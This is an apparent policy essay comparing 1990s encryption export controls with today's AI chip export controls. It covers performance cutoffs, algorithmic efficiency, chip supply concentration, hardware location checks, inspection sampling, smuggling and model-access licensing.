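The H20 cluster would also be about twice the size of Colossus 2, a data centre owned by the AI company SpaceXAI that has about 550,000 chips, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. A government or a very large company could perhaps build the H20 cluster, but it would take several times the effort that a rival with H200s would need.

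The Internet Governance Project's *Running a Race Looking Backwards* (2026) endorses the view of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, that chip controls are futile because China can combine chips and scale up its computing. James Lewis had made a similar point for CEPA about the MTOPS limits. Huang wants to sell the chips, but the arithmetic supports his claim that China can combine them. It supports calling the controls futile only if cost doesn't matter.

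Gupta and colleagues reach the same conclusion partly because they credit the H20 with three-quarters of the H100's performance. The H20's peak in 16-bit arithmetic is 15 percent of the H100's. If it were three-quarters, the example run would need only about 217,000 H20s and the cutoff would hardly matter.

### What happens to a fixed line over time

The general 40-bit limit stayed in place for six years. If the computing power a given sum buys doubles every 18 months, the cost of searching for a key fell by a factor of 2^4, or 16, in that time, so a 40-bit key in 1998 gave only as much protection as a 36-bit key in 1992.

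The H20 was designed to fit under a fixed performance limit, which falls further behind the market as newer chips get faster. A TPP of 2,400, in practice the limit for a single-die chip, is about half that of Nvidia's A100, which came out in 2020. It is 15 percent of the H100's and 4 percent of the B300's. Between the A100 and the B300, TPP rose nearly elevenfold in about five years, doubling roughly every 18 months. At that pace, a type of chip with one-eighth of the permitted performance today would reach the limit in four and a half years. The RTX 4090 has already passed the main limit of 4,800, which is why the exemption for chips outside the data-centre market matters so much.

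In both cases, a fixed limit burdens sellers and customers more over time, but its effect on the government's aim differs. As 40-bit keys became easier to break, eavesdroppers could read more of the traffic that used them, so the export limit helped the NSA more each year, as long as customers kept accepting 40-bit products.

Over time, a fixed performance cutoff leaves the permitted chips further behind the best ones, which helps the government preserve a lead. But developers also learn to do more with the same computing, which weakens the cutoff. Woodward and Rogoyski report an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If that rate holds for three years, the computing needed will fall by a factor of about 23, and a model that takes 1.1 million H20s to train today would take about 48,000.

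Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) relies on this second trend. It argues that a policy centred on hardware no longer fits AI, and cites DeepSeek's competitive models as evidence. This is a good argument against expecting a chip cutoff to keep a particular capability from China permanently. It is a weaker argument against using the cutoff to preserve a lead, because American developers can also use the better algorithms and have more chips to run them on.

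In *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology policy, proposes that officials regularly update the performance cutoff to keep pace with the industry, perhaps by defining "advanced" as Nvidia's newest designs. This would stop the cutoff from catching more and more ordinary chips, but it would not address a dangerous use that takes a fixed amount of computing.

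Under the Stanford test for computer limits, a useful limit lies between the speed of the fastest uncontrollable computer (*U*) and the speed that dangerous work needs (*M*). For AI, *U* rises as it did in the 1990s, but better algorithms also lower *M* for any given capability. The range for a useful limit can therefore shrink from both ends, and a sliding scale adjusts only for the rise in *U*.

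### Programmers anywhere and a few factories

Programmers in dozens of countries could write strong encryption software, but AI chips come from far fewer suppliers. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an argument for strict limits on advanced AI, notes that one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the circuits of AI chips, and that TSMC manufactures the vast majority of the chips. A few companies, including Nvidia, AMD and Google, design them. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* puts TSMC's share of the world's advanced chips at over 90 percent in 2023.

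A single good foreign encryption program was enough to defeat the key-length limits because it could serve the whole world. A foreign chip design, however good, can serve only as many customers as its maker can supply, and Huawei's output is still a small fraction of Nvidia's.

Some writers therefore prefer a nuclear comparison. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that governments treat AI chips like enriched uranium, because chips are physical objects, which are easier to control than algorithms or data. *Keep the Future Human* argues that chips are even easier to control than uranium, because manufacturers can build security features into them.

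Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, take nearly the opposite view. They list the lifting of restrictions on strong encryption among the precedents for AI controls and argue that AI has no distinctive hardware, so governments can't restrict its parts without restricting ordinary computing too. This is a fair description of an RTX 4090, which people buy to play games, but it fits an H200 badly because that chip is made for data centres and has few ordinary uses outside them. The uranium comparison is therefore more convincing for the fastest chips, and the encryption comparison for chips that overlap with the consumer market.

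Satellite navigation may be a closer precedent for AI chips than encryption. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how the United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China built or revived their own systems at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Foreign customers who fear losing access to American chips can likewise build their own, but that takes money, factories and years of work. Eric Young needed none of these to write his free encryption library, SSLeay.

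*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that building controls into chips would give rival countries another reason to create their own computing industry, that such an industry is inevitable, and that chip controls will then stop working as a tool of foreign policy. The incentive is real, but calling the industry inevitable leaves open when it will arrive. If the controls are meant to gain time, it matters a great deal whether that takes three years or fifteen.

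### Who suffers, and whether anyone notices

Short keys harmed the people who relied on them, including Americans who had never looked for the browser version with stronger encryption. These users could not tell when their encryption had been broken, because someone can record and decrypt a message without leaving a trace, and they could not make the message secret again. By contrast, the buyer of a slow AI chip knows its speed and loses only time and money.

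Governance features could again cause hidden harm to people at home, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), which is more sympathetic to them, says they might create new ways to steal confidential information from chips. It adds that a leak could speed up AI development by showing companies what their competitors had discovered.

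Governments also have a better chance of noticing when a chip crosses the line. Copying a program leaves the original where it was, so there is nothing missing to count. A diverted chip is no longer in its server, and large diversions are harder to hide than small ones. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that inspectors test a random sample of finished chips, for instance one in a thousand, for signs that someone has compromised the built-in security processor. If *n* chips are compromised, the chance of testing at least one of them is

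1 − 0.999^*n*.

| Compromised chips | Chance that the sample includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

The same arithmetic applies if inspectors check whether a random thousandth of a country's chips are still there, provided they can tell a real chip from a replica. They would almost certainly miss a smuggler who took ten chips, but would almost certainly detect one who took the 160,000 H200s in the example run.

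However, the need to compromise many chips is mainly a barrier to training. Aarne and Petrie note that misusing or modifying a finished model may require compromising only a few. Copying a powerful model out of a secure system might take only one compromised chip.

Some breaches of chip controls also matter less over time, because smuggled chips wear out and fall behind newer ones, whereas PGP's source code could not be unpublished. With speeds doubling every 18 months, a frontier chip has a quarter of the frontier speed three years after it is smuggled. But the model it helped to train is a file that can be copied as easily as PGP, and that file will already exist if inspectors discover the missing chips only after the training run has finished.

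### The encryption precedent applied to AI models

Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, apply the encryption precedent to AI models. They write that the controls of the 1990s failed because knowledge spread through academic publication and open-source software while industry pressure grew. They say the usual lesson is that export controls work poorly on software that people can copy and share at almost no cost. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to use, present the same problem. They add that experts can move to whichever country offers the best pay and computers, and take their knowledge with them.

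The comparison with cryptography works well for open-weight models. Once the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3 model, no government could recall every copy. The comparison works much less well for closed models, because customers send questions to the developer's computers and never receive a copy of the model.

Woodward and Rogoyski's main example shows that an export control can cut off foreigners already using an AI model, whereas no encryption rule of the 1990s could have disabled the copies of PGP already abroad. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. Most foreign customers didn't get the more widely used model back until July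 1.

The argument does not apply directly to chips because its central premise, that copying costs almost nothing, is false for chips. Woodward and Rogoyski recognise this difference when they contrast COCOM, which restricted "machines and blueprints", with a directive that restricts access to a running service. Their point about experts applies better, since an engineer who leaves Nvidia can help a Chinese competitor design a chip, although the competitor still has to find a factory that can make it.

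### The Clipper comparison

Opponents of chip tracking, including Nvidia and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, compare built-in chip controls with the Clipper chip of 1993, another part of the same history. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Chip Security Act, replies that location checks need only a software update, while Clipper required new hardware. It also says the checks can't read a chip's data and that companies would run them openly, whereas Clipper's cipher was secret.

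The reply about data is the most persuasive, because the fund estimates that a location check shows a chip's location only to within about 50 miles.

The reply about software is weaker than it sounds, because an owner can often remove or alter what an update installs. Putting the check in hardware would make it harder to defeat but also more like the Clipper chip. The open process would help outside experts find mistakes, but it wouldn't by itself limit who could later demand the records.

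According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, advocates point out that iPhones and other consumer devices already have location features. That answers the claim that such features are inherently dangerous. But people use location features to find their own devices, whereas a smuggler wants the feature on a chip to fail.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy notes that only one commercial phone ever included Clipper. That is weak evidence about whether tracked chips would sell, because phone buyers could easily choose one without it. The political opposition may also differ. *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (2019) credits the encryption disputes with creating a lasting movement of security professionals, lawyers, academics and hobbyists. They were defending private messages that anyone might send. Few people will ever own an H200, and so far the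 most prominent objections to tracking have come from the companies that sell such chips.

### The best case that chips leak too

Nobody can copy a chip, but a stronger argument for the precedent is that a border control fails when whatever makes the product valuable can cross the border in another form, and that computing can do so in several ways.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that the chip controls assume officials can check who uses a chip after its sale, detect diversion through other countries, and prevent restricted buyers from renting computing or combining weaker chips, but that the controls themselves make none of this possible. The November 2026 rule has since set a numerical threshold for rented computing, but officials still depend largely on what data centres report about their customers.

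A chip design is also a file and can travel as easily as source code. CSIS reports an allegation that Huawei used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC. If these were the dies that Huawei joins in pairs to make its Ascend 910C, they would be enough for a million finished chips, whose combined peak speed would be nearly five times what the example training run needs. Smuggling is another route, and the middle estimate for 2024 was 140,000 chips, which the Center for AI Safety Action Fund values at $5 billion to $7 billion. That is close to the number of H200s in the example, although the smuggled chips were of several kinds and went to many buyers.

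These figures show that controls on chips can leak as encryption controls did, even though chips are physical objects. But each of these routes has limited capacity and people have to keep paying to use it, whereas PGP's source code had to leave the United States only once. When the leak through TSMC became known, Huawei needed a new source for its next million dies. Smugglers have to find a new shipment each time. Renting the computing for the example run would take more than 200 data centres if each stayed within the November limit of 12 million TPP, and they could not legally pool their work.

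Chatham House, a London think tank, concludes that "any single point of control will be circumvented". It recommends combining limits on the computing used for training with controls on access to finished models and checks on cloud customers, because getting around all three would take much more effort. That is a reasonable plan for computing, where each control adds to the effort of evasion. It would have done little for encryption in the 1990s, because one copy of a strong program on a foreign server would have gotten around every control at once.
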